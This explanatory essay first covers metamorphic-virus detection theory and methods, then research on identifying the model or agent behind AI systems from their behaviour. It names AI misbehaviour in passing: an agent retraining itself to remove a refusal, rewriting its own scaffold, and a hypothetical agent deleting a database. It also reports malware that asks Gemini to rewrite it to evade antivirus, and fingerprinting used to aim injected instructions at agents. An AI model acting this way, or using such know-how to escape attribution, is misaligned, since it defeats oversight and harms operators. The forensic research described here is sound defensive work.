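The proof connects viruses to satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Spinellis describes a virus with three parts: replication code that includes the formula, a flag that starts as "false", and a counter that starts at 0. In each generation, the virus reads the counter's binary digits as values for the variables and evaluates the formula. If the result is true, the flag becomes "true" and stays that way in all later copies.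 The counter then goes up by one.

For the formula $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land \lnot x_0$, which is true when at least one variable is true and $x_0$ is false, the virus needs four generations to try every combination:

| Counter | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | False | False | False |
| 1 | True | False | False | False |
| 2 | False | True | True | True |
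| 3 | True | True | False | True |

A copy with the counter at 4 and the flag set to "true" can be a descendant of the original virus if and only if the formula can be satisfied. A fast and perfectly reliable detector would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. Working through the generations is easy with two variables, but with 50 variables there would be more than a quadrillion of them. The construction shows only that detection is at least as hard as satisfiability, which is the part of NP-completeness that matters to a defender.

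As with W, a detector that is allowed a few errors avoids the difficulty. It can report every program that contains this replication code, without checking the flag or the counter. Spinellis notes that such a detector would run in time proportional to the length of the file and would be wrong only about copies that could never arise. NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, and heuristics may still do well on typical cases. Selçuk and colleagues make this point about a similar result by Borello and Mé on deciding whether one program is a metamorphic variant of another.

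### Counting instructions

One heuristic relies on the fact that a rewritten program often uses roughly the same mix of instructions as before. Bashari Rad and Masrom (2011), in *Metamorphic Virus Detection in Portable Executables Using Opcodes Statistical Feature*, compare two programs as follows:

1. They convert each program's machine code into readable instructions and split it into subroutines.
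2. For each subroutine, they calculate what share of the instructions is of each type.
3. They compare each subroutine in one program with every subroutine in the other and keep the smallest distance.
4. They average these smallest distances, repeat the process in the other direction and average the two results.

One of their two measures of distance between subroutines X and Y is

$$d(X, Y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - y_i)^2$$

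where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the shares of instruction type $i$. If the distance between two programs is below a chosen threshold, the method treats them as versions of the same program.

The test covered three variants of a virus called Evol, eight of one called Evul and eight ordinary programs. At a threshold of 0.186, the published distances match 28 of the 31 pairs of variants of the same virus. No virus matched an ordinary program, so a scanner looking for Evol and Evul would have raised no false alarms. But 10 of the 28 pairs of ordinary programs matched each other. WordPad and the Windows command-line help program were only 0.062 apart, and a threshold just low enough to separate them would have matched only 16 of the 31 virus pairs.

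The method did badly at telling whether one program is a later version of another. It confused WordPad with a help program, an error that matters little to an antivirus company but a great deal to someone tracking versions of a program. The reported results also come from the same 19 files used to choose the thresholds. Simple changes can also defeat the method. Three of the Evul variants were further from the rest because the virus had inserted many instructions that do nothing.

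Methods that learn from samples often have another weakness, which Rudd and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. These methods treat recognition as a closed-set task, in which every sample belongs to a class known from training, although new malware appears all the time.

### Matching what the code does

Semantic matching compares the operations code performs and ignores how the programmer or the virus has written them. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Mihai Christodorescu's group that uses templates analysts write by hand. One template describes a loop that decrypts code, and another the sending of mass email. The tool disassembles a program, maps the possible paths through each function and translates the instructions into a common form that doesn't depend on the processor. It then looks for each template in the result.

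The tool returns either "yes" or "don't know". Matching templates perfectly is undecidable, like detecting viruses, so the tool returns "don't know" when it can't find a match. This lets it stop without giving a wrong verdict.

Christodorescu's group tested its prototype on seven variants each of three email worms (programs that spread by themselves over a network). It detected every variant of Netsky and Bagle but none of Sober, because it couldn't handle calls to a Visual Basic library that Sober used. It raised no false alarms on harmless programs, classifying 97.78% as benign and failing to disassemble the other 2.22%. But a match shows only that a program behaves in a certain way, such as sending mass email. Netsky and Bagle both do that, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell which worm it is.

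### Watching system calls

However a program rewrites itself, it has to ask the operating system whenever it wants to open a file or send data over a network. A monitor can record these requests, called system calls, and compare their order with known patterns. Touili and Ye (2019), in *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code*, write such patterns in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, malware that wants to start whenever the computer does may look up the location of its own file and later add an entry to the Windows registry:

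$$F\big(\text{look up own file} \,\land\, F(\text{write registry entry})\big)$$

Here $F$ means "at some point from now on". The pattern stays the same whichever instructions lead up to the two calls.

Many legitimate installers make the same two calls, so a match is only a reason for suspicion. Cohen had raised this problem with a more extreme example, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) that compiles a new version of itself. It meets Cohen's definition of a virus because it writes an evolved copy of itself into another program, yet it is doing what its users want. Cohen concluded that perfect detection by behaviour is also impossible.

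Monitoring also misses anything a program does only when it isn't being watched. Rudd and colleagues describe malware that checks whether it is running in a test environment and behaves differently if it is. Analysts can look for hidden triggers by exploring paths through the code and calculating which input would lead down each one. Selçuk and colleagues report that the MineSweeper tool found the trigger in every malware sample in its test, in 2 to 28 minutes each.

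### Modelling the changes themselves

Touili and Ye included the self-modification in their model of the program. Without running the program, their tool analyses every sequence of steps that the model allows and looks for one that matches a malicious pattern. This technique is known as model checking.

In one of their small examples, a program contains an instruction that puts a value in memory. A later instruction overwrites the first, turning it into a jump to code that copies a file. An analyser that treats the code as fixed would conclude that the program can never reach the file-copying call.

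Their model is based on a pushdown system, which describes a program as a set of rules for moving between points in its code while keeping track of unfinished function calls on a stack. Touili and Ye add rules that change the rules. If $\theta$ is the current set of rules, a modifying step removes one rule $r_1$ and adds another, $r_2$:

$$\theta' = (\theta \setminus \{r_1\}) \cup \{r_2\}$$

The program's state then consists of its position, its stack and its current set of rules. Since all the possible rules are on a finite list, the number of possible sets is also finite, and the analysis can cover them all. Converting the model into an ordinary pushdown system can make it exponentially larger. For one randomly generated model with about 10,000 rules, the conversion took more than 25 days, while Touili and Ye's direct method checked the original model in just over two minutes.

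Touili and Ye tested the tool on 892 malware samples: 344 from two malware libraries, 288 email worms from a third collection and 260 from a malware generator. When the model included the self-modification, the tool identified all 892 as malicious and correctly classified 19 harmless Windows XP programs. When they treated the modifying instructions as ordinary ones, the tool detected none of the malware.

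The zero was inevitable because Touili and Ye used self-modifying versions of the samples in which the malicious part was unreachable unless the code changed, and the analysis ignored those changes. The same is true of the 13 worms in their companion paper, *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019). The experiment shows that modelling the changes can recover behaviour hidden by them, but not how much real malware hides its behaviour in this way.

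The 892 successes are stronger evidence, although a separate tool first had to unpack any compressed or encrypted programs. Nineteen harmless programs are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 10%, the detection tool would still classify all 19 correctly about one time in seven. In another test, the tool found all 205 newly generated samples, while commercial antivirus products found between 1.4% and 82.4%. Touili and Ye had added the self-modifying code to these samples as well, so the comparison favoured a tool built to handle it.

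### Malware that calls a language model

A virus that rewrites itself has traditionally had to carry its own rewriting program, which applies a fixed set of rules. Madani (2024) argues in *Metamorphic Malware Evolution* that the limited variety of such programs' output often makes it easy to detect. A language model could produce far more varied versions.

In November 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described PROMPTFLUX, an early attempt at malware that uses an AI model to rewrite itself. The script contained instructions to request new code from Google's Gemini model to help it evade antivirus software, and one version requested a complete rewrite every hour. PROMPTFLUX seemed to be still in development. In one sample its developer had disabled the function that would have replaced the script's code, and Google saw no evidence that the malware could break into a victim's device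 or network. In February 2026 the same group described HONESTCUE, which doesn't rewrite itself but requests the code for its next stage from Gemini and compiles it in memory.

Touili and Ye's method would not work on code that malware receives from a remote model, because the program doesn't contain a finite list of the possible changes. But such malware has to carry an access key and a prompt, which a byte signature may match as long as the malware leaves them unchanged. It also sends its requests over the network to a company that can read them and cancel the key. An attacker could avoid this by running a model on the victim's machine, but that requires a large file and enough computing power to run the model.

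Malware that rewrites itself could check that a new version still works by running unit tests, which are small checks that a piece of code gives the expected results. Madani tried this on ordinary Python programs, using a language model to rewrite the code. A common measure called pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes its tests. A model could score perfectly by returning the original code, so Madani adds a second measure, variation@k, for how much the code has changed. Passing the tests shows only that two versions agree on the cases tested. It doesn't prove that they are equivalent, which Cohen showed to be undecidable in general.

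### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

A metamorphic virus changes its code to avoid detection while continuing to do the same thing, whereas an agent usually changes itself to do something better or differently. When the software company's agent tells itself to run every test before submitting, it deliberately changes its behaviour. The retraining that Irregular demonstrated could even remove a refusal. An equivalence test would have correctly found that the old and new versions were not equivalent, even though the new version came directly from the old one.

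Different agents can also be functionally equivalent. Two companies might independently build agents that fix the same bugs equally well. Antivirus software can treat equivalent programs alike, since it should block anything that behaves like a worm, whoever wrote it. But an investigator who wants to know which company's agent deleted a database has to tell the two agents apart. Functional equivalence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two agents to be the same, so it can't serve as the general invariant.

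The formal definitions of a virus are more helpful here than the detection methods because they are based on descent. Chess and White's definition requires that every version eventually be able to produce every other. This would exclude most self-modifying agents, because an agent that has improved its tools has no reason to go back to the old ones. Cohen's definition of evolution, which Augusto (2026) restates in *Metamorphism*, requires only that each version produce the next. This is close to what lineage means for agents, and it allows the function to change between versions.

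The impossibility proofs also apply to agents, because an agent that can run code could run a detector on its own files and then do the opposite of what the detector predicted. But the proofs are about detectors that can examine only the program. With a complete and honest record of every copy, it is easy to answer Spinellis's question of whether one version descends from another, which is hard to answer from the code alone. The proofs also don't affect hash comparisons, which don't involve predicting what a program will do.

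Each detection method needs something to stay constant, and an agent may not provide it:

| Method | What has to stay constant | In an agent that changes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Byte signature | A stretch of code or text | The agent can rewrite its prompts and code, though it may leave a key or a software library alone |
| Instruction counts | The mix of instructions | New tools change the mix in the code; the mix of actions may last longer |
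| Semantic matching | A characteristic operation | The loop that calls a model and runs its commands probably survives, but nearly all agents have one |
| System calls | A characteristic order of requests | The order depends on the task as well as the agent |
| Model checking | A known list of possible changes | This can work if the operator allows only approved edits, but not if the agent can write any code |

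An agent that isn't trying to hide is in one respect easier to identify than a metamorphic virus, which alters the features that scanners look for. An agent that rewrites its file editor to improve it has no reason to disguise anything else, such as the fingerprint of its underlying model. A hostile operator could, however, tell an agent to disguise those features as well.

Tolerating errors also causes more problems with agents than with viruses. False alarms are tolerable in virus detection because they fall mostly on programs that hardly anyone has, such as a copy of W that happens not to spread. But similar agents are common. Many people may run mini-SWE-agent with the same model and slightly different prompts, so a detector that flags everything resembling the company's agent would mostly flag other people's agents.

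## Recognising the model from an agent's actions

An agent can rewrite its prompt, tools and scaffold and still run on the same model, so the model is the obvious candidate for a feature that stays constant. But if a provider hosts the model, only that provider can check the weights directly. Everyone else has to infer which model the agent uses from its writing and actions, which also depend on the scaffold.

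### Asking the model questions

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked 25 models ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 answers gave the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" every time. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) got much better results by comparing how models word their answers. It sends an application eight questions, such as who created it, when its training data ends and whether climate change is real. It also makes a harmful request, because models phrase refusals differently. A good question draws different answers from different models but similar answers from one model under different system prompts, so even a false answer helps if the model gives it consistently.

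To train the classifier, Pasquini and colleagues collected answers from 42 model versions, each run under 75 configurations with varying system prompts and sampling settings. The classifier identified the right version 95.3% of the time when tested with system prompts that were not used in training. Its accuracy was among the lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model. When they left a model out of training and only added its answers to the reference database afterwards, accuracy averaged about 81%.

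LLMmap can therefore work with an unfamiliar prompt, but a scaffold interferes in more ways than a prompt does. Wang and colleagues tested LLMmap on 24 newer models running inside three coding agents, and it identified the correct model only 45% to 57% of the time.

### Three pairs of coding tasks

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang et al.) presents LIDAR, a method that uses how an agent works as evidence of which model it runs on. LIDAR is meant to catch a provider that secretly swaps models. The developer runs the agent, so they can record every command, edit and test result, far more than an outsider would see.

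LIDAR gives the agent three small tasks, each in two versions:

| Task | Version A | Version B | What LIDAR looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY: fix a function that mishandles text made up of spaces | No instruction to test the fix | The prompt also requires a test run | Whether the agent checks its work after the last edit, and how |
| RECOVER: run the tests, then fix a function that detects even numbers | The first test run works normally | The first test run fails with a temporary error | Whether the agent simply retries or looks for the cause |
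| RESOLVE: make a function convert usernames to lowercase | The tests agree with the instructions | One outdated test requires the original capitals | Whether the agent follows the instructions, and whether it alters the test |

Different models can take different steps to reach the same correct fix. In one VERIFY run, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up where else the code was used and ran the tests.

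The six trajectories from the six runs together count as one sample. LIDAR converts each sample into 272 numbers. Of these, 144 describe behaviour in a particular version of a task, such as whether the agent left its last edit untested in VERIFY-A. The other 128 are averages and standard deviations, across the six runs, of measures such as how often the agent repeats a command. LIDAR does not use response times, file paths or any model names in the records.

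For enrolment, Wang and colleagues collected 15 samples from each model. LIDAR then scores a new sample $\mathbf{x}$ against each enrolled model $c$:

$$\text{score of } c = \log\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{i}\; e^{-D_i^2/(2t)}\Big), \qquad D_i^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_i)^{\top} V^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}_i)$$

Each enrolled sample $i$ of model $c$ gives one reference point $\mathbf{r}_i$. LIDAR moves this point three-quarters of the way towards the model's average so that one odd run has less influence. $D_i$ is the distance from the new sample to $\mathbf{r}_i$, and the mean is over all of the model's enrolled samples. The matrix $V$ records how much each feature varies between runs of the same model and how much the features vary together. Differences in habits that change from run to run therefore add little to the distance, and two features that measure nearly the same thing don't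 count twice.

The constant $t$ controls how quickly a reference point's influence falls with distance. Wang and colleagues set it to 4, so a point at a squared distance of 8 enters the mean as $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and one at 80 enters as about 0.00005. A new sample therefore scores well if it lies close to at least some of a model's reference points. LIDAR picks the model with the highest score.

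That model may still be a poor match, so a separate detector accepts or rejects it. The detector computes a value from how good the best match is, how far it is ahead of the next candidate and how close the sample is to the enrolled ones. If the value falls below a threshold, LIDAR returns "unknown".

### How well LIDAR works

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families in the OpenCode, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent scaffolds. In the closed-set test, they compared LIDAR with LLMmap and two other methods that examine text. These were Model Equality Testing (MET), which compares the distribution of a service's responses with a reference, and ZeroPrint, which measures how answers change when the question changes slightly.

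| Method | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDAR | 91.39% | 98.89% | 96.30% |
| MET | 77.08% | 81.25% | 66.67% |
| ZeroPrint | 62.50% | 66.67% | 41.67% |
| LLMmap | 44.58% | 56.67% | 56.11% |

The comparison somewhat favours LIDAR, the only method of the four designed for coding agents. MET normally checks whether two services run the same model, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to choose among 24 models. The result for mini-SWE-agent is the most convincing, because the team had chosen LIDAR's features and settings using the other two scaffolds.

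The full method averaged 95.14% accuracy across OpenCode and OpenHands. Accuracy fell to 92.36% without VERIFY, 91.67% without RECOVER and 88.19% without RESOLVE. Some of each drop may come from having two fewer runs to learn from. No single habit identifies a model. In a typical correct match, it took 25 to 31 groups of related features to account for 80% of the evidence.

In the open-set test, Wang and colleagues enrolled 16 models, used four others to train the detector and held out four more as unknown models. Across the three scaffolds, LIDAR accepted and correctly named 70.83% to 75.83% of samples from enrolled models. It wrongly matched 11.67% to 15.00% of samples from unknown models to an enrolled one. LLMmap, which didn't have the four extra models for training its detector, wrongly accepted at least 90% of those from unknown models.

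These results all depend on knowing the scaffold. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate set of references for each one, and didn't test LIDAR on a scaffold it had no references for. They also didn't test agents that switch between models during a task, or models that deliberately imitate another model's habits. When they told six models to hide or misstate their identity, accuracy fell from 97.22% to 91.67% in mini-SWE-agent and didn't change in OpenCode. But a model can give a false name without changing how it works. They cite earlier research, GhostPrint, in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

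### What happens when the scaffold changes

The test that matters most for an agent that rewrites its scaffold is missing. The closest evidence comes from browser agents, which click and type on websites. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, all in a scaffold called Midscene.js. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. Any website could run such a script without the agent noticing.

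A classifier then predicted the model from 41 features of each visit, such as the pause before the first action and the share of clicks that landed on links. Lugoloobi and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and mistaken identifications. The average across the models was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Some models were much easier to recognise than others. The score was 0.96 for Seed-2.0-Lite on one set and only 0.45 for GLM-4.6V-Flash on another. Models were harder to recognise from short visits, with an average score of 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after 100.

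They repeated the experiment with six of the models in a second scaffold, Browser Use, which gives the model the text of the page as well as a screenshot. Guessing among six models would score about 0.17.

| Scaffold used for training | Tested in Midscene.js | Tested in Browser Use |
|---|---|---|
| Midscene.js | 0.81–0.83 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Browser Use | 0.10–0.21 | 0.80–0.81 |
| Both | 0.75–0.81 | 0.74–0.78 |

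A classifier trained on only one scaffold identified models in the other no better than guessing. After training on both, it did nearly as well in each as a classifier trained only on that scaffold. The models still behaved differently from one another in the new scaffold, but reference data from the old scaffold did not help identify them.

Changing the prompt alone also lowered the classifier's score, from 0.917 to 0.443, when Lugoloobi and colleagues gave four models a fixed six-step shopping procedure. Retraining on visits that followed the procedure raised it to 0.955. Random pauses between actions also made the original classifier less accurate, but one trained on delayed visits largely recovered.

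The company's agent could unintentionally disrupt LIDAR in the same way. VERIFY-A measures whether an agent tests its work when nobody has told it to, but this agent has added a line to its own prompt telling it to run every test, so its runs in version A would look more like another model's runs in version B. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that in one generic scaffold, GPT-5.5 made 69% of its edits with Python scripts and Claude Opus 4.7 only 4.6%. If an agent wrote itself a new editor, as Live-SWE-agent did, that difference could also disappear. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that in some tightly constrained scaffolds, the scaffold affects behaviour more than the model does.

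The browser experiment may exaggerate the problem for a self-modifying agent. Midscene.js and Browser Use are separate products, whereas a scaffold that an agent has edited a few times still resembles the original. None of these experiments measured how recognition declines as edits build up.

An investigator with a copy of the rewritten scaffold could run every candidate model in it to collect new reference samples. LIDAR's setup of 24 models, 15 samples per model and six runs per sample would require 2,160 runs for each version of the scaffold. Using nine samples per model would reduce this to 1,296 runs and lower accuracy by about one percentage point. But an agent that makes a new tool every few steps would soon make the samples out of date.

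The company can more easily connect a clean copy of mini-SWE-agent to the same model service and run LIDAR there. The result doesn't depend on how the agent has changed its own scaffold, and it shows whether the provider still serves the expected model, as long as the provider doesn't treat the test differently from the agent's requests. An outsider who meets the agent on a website can't do this.

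### Questions that work across scaffolds

An outsider can do better by asking the agent to choose among fixed options. Yan and colleagues designed CAPTA to help a website or online service identify the model behind a visiting agent, for example to attack the agent with instructions that work on that model. Before answering the agent's request, the service presents multiple-choice questions as if they were a CAPTCHA, a test normally used to keep bots out.

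The questions have no right answer. One asks for a classic shape for a board-game token. Four models chose "meeple", a small wooden figure, in all 20 trials. After Yan and colleagues removed that option, GPT-5.6-Luna nearly always chose the knight, Claude Sonnet 5 the thimble, Gemini 3.7 Flash the cone and Kimi K2.6 the car. CAPTA uses a language model to search for options whose removal will make models that agreed choose differently.

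To identify a model, CAPTA adds up how likely each candidate $m$ would have been to give the observed answers $x_i$:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_m \sum_i \log \hat{P}_{m,i}(x_i), \qquad \hat{P}_{m,i}(o) = \frac{\text{times } m \text{ chose } o + 1}{\text{trials} + \text{number of options}}$$

The added 1 prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out. In the token example, Kimi chose the car in all 20 trials with six options left, which gives a probability of 21/26. GPT-5.6-Luna never chose it, which gives 1/26. One answer of "car" therefore favours Kimi over GPT-5.6-Luna by 21 to 1. When Yan and colleagues queried 25 models directly, ten such questions identified the right one 99.0% of the time.

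They then tested seven models in four popular agents (OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness), using the same references for all four. Accuracy averaged 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. With ten answers, it was lowest for Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw, at 67.1%. OpenClaw adds a notice that external content is untrusted, which seems to have changed the model's choices. With 30 answers, accuracy for that pair rose to 96.5%.

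These percentages are less precise than they look, because each comes from 1,000 random draws that reuse the same five answers to each question. The contrast with the browser agents is still large, plausibly because a scaffold decides which actions a browser agent can take and how it sees the page, whereas it can pass on a multiple-choice question and its answer almost unchanged.

CAPTA relies on the agent answering honestly. None of the agents refused when the questions came as part of a weather service they had installed, but an operator who knew about the method could make an agent answer at random. Yan and colleagues suggest mixing in genuine CAPTCHAs, which an agent has to solve to continue. That would discourage refusals, but it's hard to see how it would expose a random answer to a question about board-game tokens.

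Choices between tools also seem to survive changes to the prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it calls. They do this 50 times in each of 20 situations. AgentProv then compares the shares with those of a reference model:

$$T = \lVert \varphi^{R} - \varphi^{S} \rVert_2^2$$

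where $\varphi^R$ and $\varphi^S$ list how often the reference and the suspect service chose each tool. To find out how large $T$ could get by chance, the program shuffles the two sets of choices together 1,000 times and recalculates it. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, AgentProv concludes that the models differ.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. When a provider added its own system prompt, AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for MET, but this test covered only five fairly small models. AgentProv is also narrower in scope than LIDAR or CAPTA, since it checks a claim about one model and doesn't search a list of candidates.

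### When the weights change too

If an agent retrains or replaces its model, as in Irregular's experiment, the references may stop matching because the model itself has changed. AgentProv's results suggest that some resemblance can survive retraining. The Hermes models were made by giving three different base models the same further training. Each still chose tools more like its own base than like the other Hermes models, though the test could still distinguish it from its base.

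Identifying the unknown parent of a modified model is harder than recognising an unmodified model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 modified models back to their parents. It ranked the true parent first for five of them and in the top three for 11. This doesn't contradict Pasquini and colleagues' 95%, because they didn't design LLMmap for this task. But a method that recognises an unmodified model may fail to recognise its descendants.

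### Recognising agents in conversation

Some agents, such as customer-service assistants and automated scammers, mainly talk to people. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, studied what ordinary conversation reveals about them. A "detective" model produced 240,000 transcripts by chatting about 70 topics with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts. A simple classifier using words, short runs of characters and features such as punctuation identified the right model 98% of the time. It distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from the larger GPT-OSS-120B with 95% accuracy.

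That test doesn't show how well the classifier would work on a new prompt, because White and colleagues used separate prompts for training and testing only in their other main experiment. In that experiment, a second program compared two conversations to predict whether they came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five others. Every non-matching pair used the same model with different prompts, which is the hardest case.

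White and colleagues scored the program by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching one. Guessing gives 0.5. The program reached 0.768 with one pair of conversations and 0.943 with 50 conversations per agent. With 50 conversations, it linked 76.1% of matching agents at a threshold that wrongly linked 7.3% of non-matching ones. With a single pair, it linked only 36.7% of matching agents at a threshold that wrongly linked 9.5% of non-matching ones.

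Early messages were the most useful. In a smaller test with one model, AUC was 0.871 with three replies and 0.688 with only the first reply. Having another model paraphrase every reply lowered the AUC by about 0.10, but combining ten pairs of conversations raised it to 0.94.

The method also worked on real services. On five airlines' chatbots, it reached 0.867 after White and colleagues removed the airlines' names, changed the flight details and dropped the first message. On conversations with suspected scammers, it reached 0.96, but this fell to 0.81 without the repeated messages that some scammers had sent to several people.

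By this definition, an agent that rewrites its prompt becomes a different agent, even if the model is the same. Given labelled conversations produced with each prompt, a classifier could distinguish a prompt from a two-sentence summary of it nearly 99% of the time, but from a paraphrase less than 80% of the time. An investigator who matches conversations may therefore be able to follow an agent through small changes of wording but lose it after a major rewrite.

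### Why most matches can be wrong

When 50 of 1,000 samples came from enrolled models, as in the earlier example, wrong names already outnumbered right ones. Suppose an investigator examines 1,000 sessions, of which only 10 come from enrolled models. LIDAR's results are roughly 73% correct acceptance and 12% false acceptance. At those rates it would correctly name the model in about 7 of the 10 sessions and wrongly match about 119 of the other 990. In general, the share of matches that are correct is

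$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.73}{0.01 \times 0.73 + 0.99 \times 0.12} \approx 0.06$$

where $p$ is the share of sessions from enrolled models, $a$ the rate of correct acceptance and $f$ the rate of false acceptance. (The formula leaves out enrolled models that LIDAR accepts under the wrong name.) About one match in 17 would be right.

LIDAR's stricter calibration, with 58.75% correct and 2.5% false acceptance, would give about 6 correct matches and 25 false ones. With 73% correct acceptance, false acceptance would have to fall to about 0.7% for even half of the matches to be right. Researchers would need around 400 sessions from unknown models with no false matches to be reasonably confident of a rate that low. The LIDAR test had only four unknown models.

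CAPTA has the same difficulty. With 20 of its 25 models enrolled and 30 questions, it correctly named 94.7% of the known models but wrongly accepted 10.1% of the unknown ones, even though Yan and colleagues queried the models directly. In the example, those rates would give about 9 correct matches and 100 false ones. With only five models enrolled, it wrongly accepted 2.1% of the unknown ones. A longer list leaves fewer models unknown, but each of those is more likely to resemble a model on the list.

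For browser agents, the models that a classifier most easily recognises after training on them can be the hardest to flag as unknown when they are left out of the training data. Seed-2.0-Lite was among the most recognisable models in the closed-set test by Lugoloobi and colleagues. When they left it out of the training data, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks.

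Collecting more sessions from the same agent helps if the errors are random. It helps much less if the agent runs on an unlisted sibling of an enrolled model, because the sibling will probably resemble the enrolled model in every session.

A company auditing its own provider has far better odds, because it has one service to check and a specific claim to test. Substitution is also common enough to be worth looking for. AgentProv cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave responses that differed from the reference.

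### Why a model match doesn't identify an agent

Even a correct match identifies only the model, which the company shares with the provider's other customers. If a match links the deletion of a database to that model, the company and all the other customers remain possible sources, as does the copy on the second machine.

A mismatch doesn't clear the company's agent either, because the agent or its copy might have switched to another model.

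Knowing the product narrows the search a little. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguishes browsing agents such as Comet, Manus and ChatGPT Agent, partly by the properties their browsers report to websites. But each product has many users, and an agent that can edit its scaffold may be able to change what its browser reports.

Matching conversations comes closer to identifying a particular agent, because it takes the system prompt into account. White and colleagues propose using it to link scams to the same criminal group. But two groups would look like one if they copied the same prompt from a public forum, and one group would look like several if it gave each of its agents a different prompt.

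An investigator who has identified the model would still need the provider's records to find out which customer is using it. If the agent runs an open model on its operator's own hardware, no provider has those records.

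## Recognising an agent by its working habits after a rewrite

Many customers use the same model as the company's agent, but far fewer run it in the same scaffold. If the model and scaffold together produce a recognisable style, an observer could narrow the search further than by identifying the model alone. LIDAR relied on such a style and needed new reference samples for each scaffold. When an agent rewrites its own scaffold, the style helps only if enough of it survives each rewrite. The evidence for this is indirect, because researchers have mostly compared separate agents rather than successive versions of the same agent.

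### Turning a run into symbols

ProcGrep, a library that Oderinwale introduced in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compares agents by the actions they take and the order they take them in. Oderinwale used it on between 278 and 499 trajectories from each of ten coding agents. Seven of the agents ran in a scaffold called SWE-agent, and the other three ran in DARS, Agentless and Moatless. The method works as follows:

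1. ProcGrep translates every step of a trajectory into a symbol, such as "search the repository", "read a file", "edit" or "run a test". Different commands that do the same job get the same symbol.
2. It finds the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often and merges them into a new symbol. If agents often run a test straight after an edit, "edit, then test" becomes one symbol.
3. It repeats the merging until it has 192 symbols, so common routines of several steps also get symbols of their own. Oderinwale chose 192 because vocabularies of about that size separated the agents best.
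4. It counts how often each agent uses each symbol.

A classifier trained on these patterns attributed 85.7% of unseen trajectories to the right agent, compared with 11.1% by chance. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on tasks absent from the training data, so the classifier wasn't just recognising tasks. Some habits are easy to see. With Claude 4, 60% of transitions between actions went from reading one file to reading another. Moatless went straight from an edit to submission nearly 16 times as often as the baseline. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both in SWE-agent, were the hardest to tell apart.

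The 85.7% mixes the effects of the scaffold and the model. DARS and Moatless each ran with only one model, which no other agent used, so a classifier that recognises Moatless could be responding to the scaffold, to DeepSeek-V3 or to both. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of how coding agents are built, notes more generally that comparing agents with different models can't separate the two effects.

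### Measuring how far apart two agents are

To compare two agents directly, Oderinwale used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is based on entropy, which measures how varied an agent's actions are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v), \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H(m) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of the first agent's actions that are of type $v$, $q(v)$ is the same share for the second agent, and $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$. The divergence is 0 if each type of action makes up the same share of both agents' actions, and 1 if the agents have no types of action in common.

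Suppose the company's agent spends half its actions reading files and half editing them, while another company's agent spends half reading files and half running tests.

| Action | Company's agent ($p$) | Other agent ($q$) | Average ($m$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Edit | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Test | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Each agent chooses equally between two actions, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The average of their action distributions has an entropy of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The divergence is therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits.

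Oderinwale reports three values for real agents:

| Pair | Divergence |
|---|---|
| A teacher model and the student trained on its trajectories | 0.250 |
| Models from one family but different generations | 0.518 |
| The same model in two scaffolds | 0.533 |

The student in the first pair is an open model with 32 billion weights, and its teacher is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They have different developers and base models, but their habits were the most alike of any pair in the study. Anyone with enough of an agent's trajectories could therefore train another model to work similarly. This makes a close match in habits weak evidence that two agents share a model, and weaker evidence that one descends from the other.

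The other two values are nearly equal, so moving a model to another scaffold changed its habits about as much as replacing it with a model from another generation. If the habits of the company's agent suddenly shifted by 0.5, an observer couldn't tell from the size of the shift whether the agent had rewritten its scaffold or switched models.

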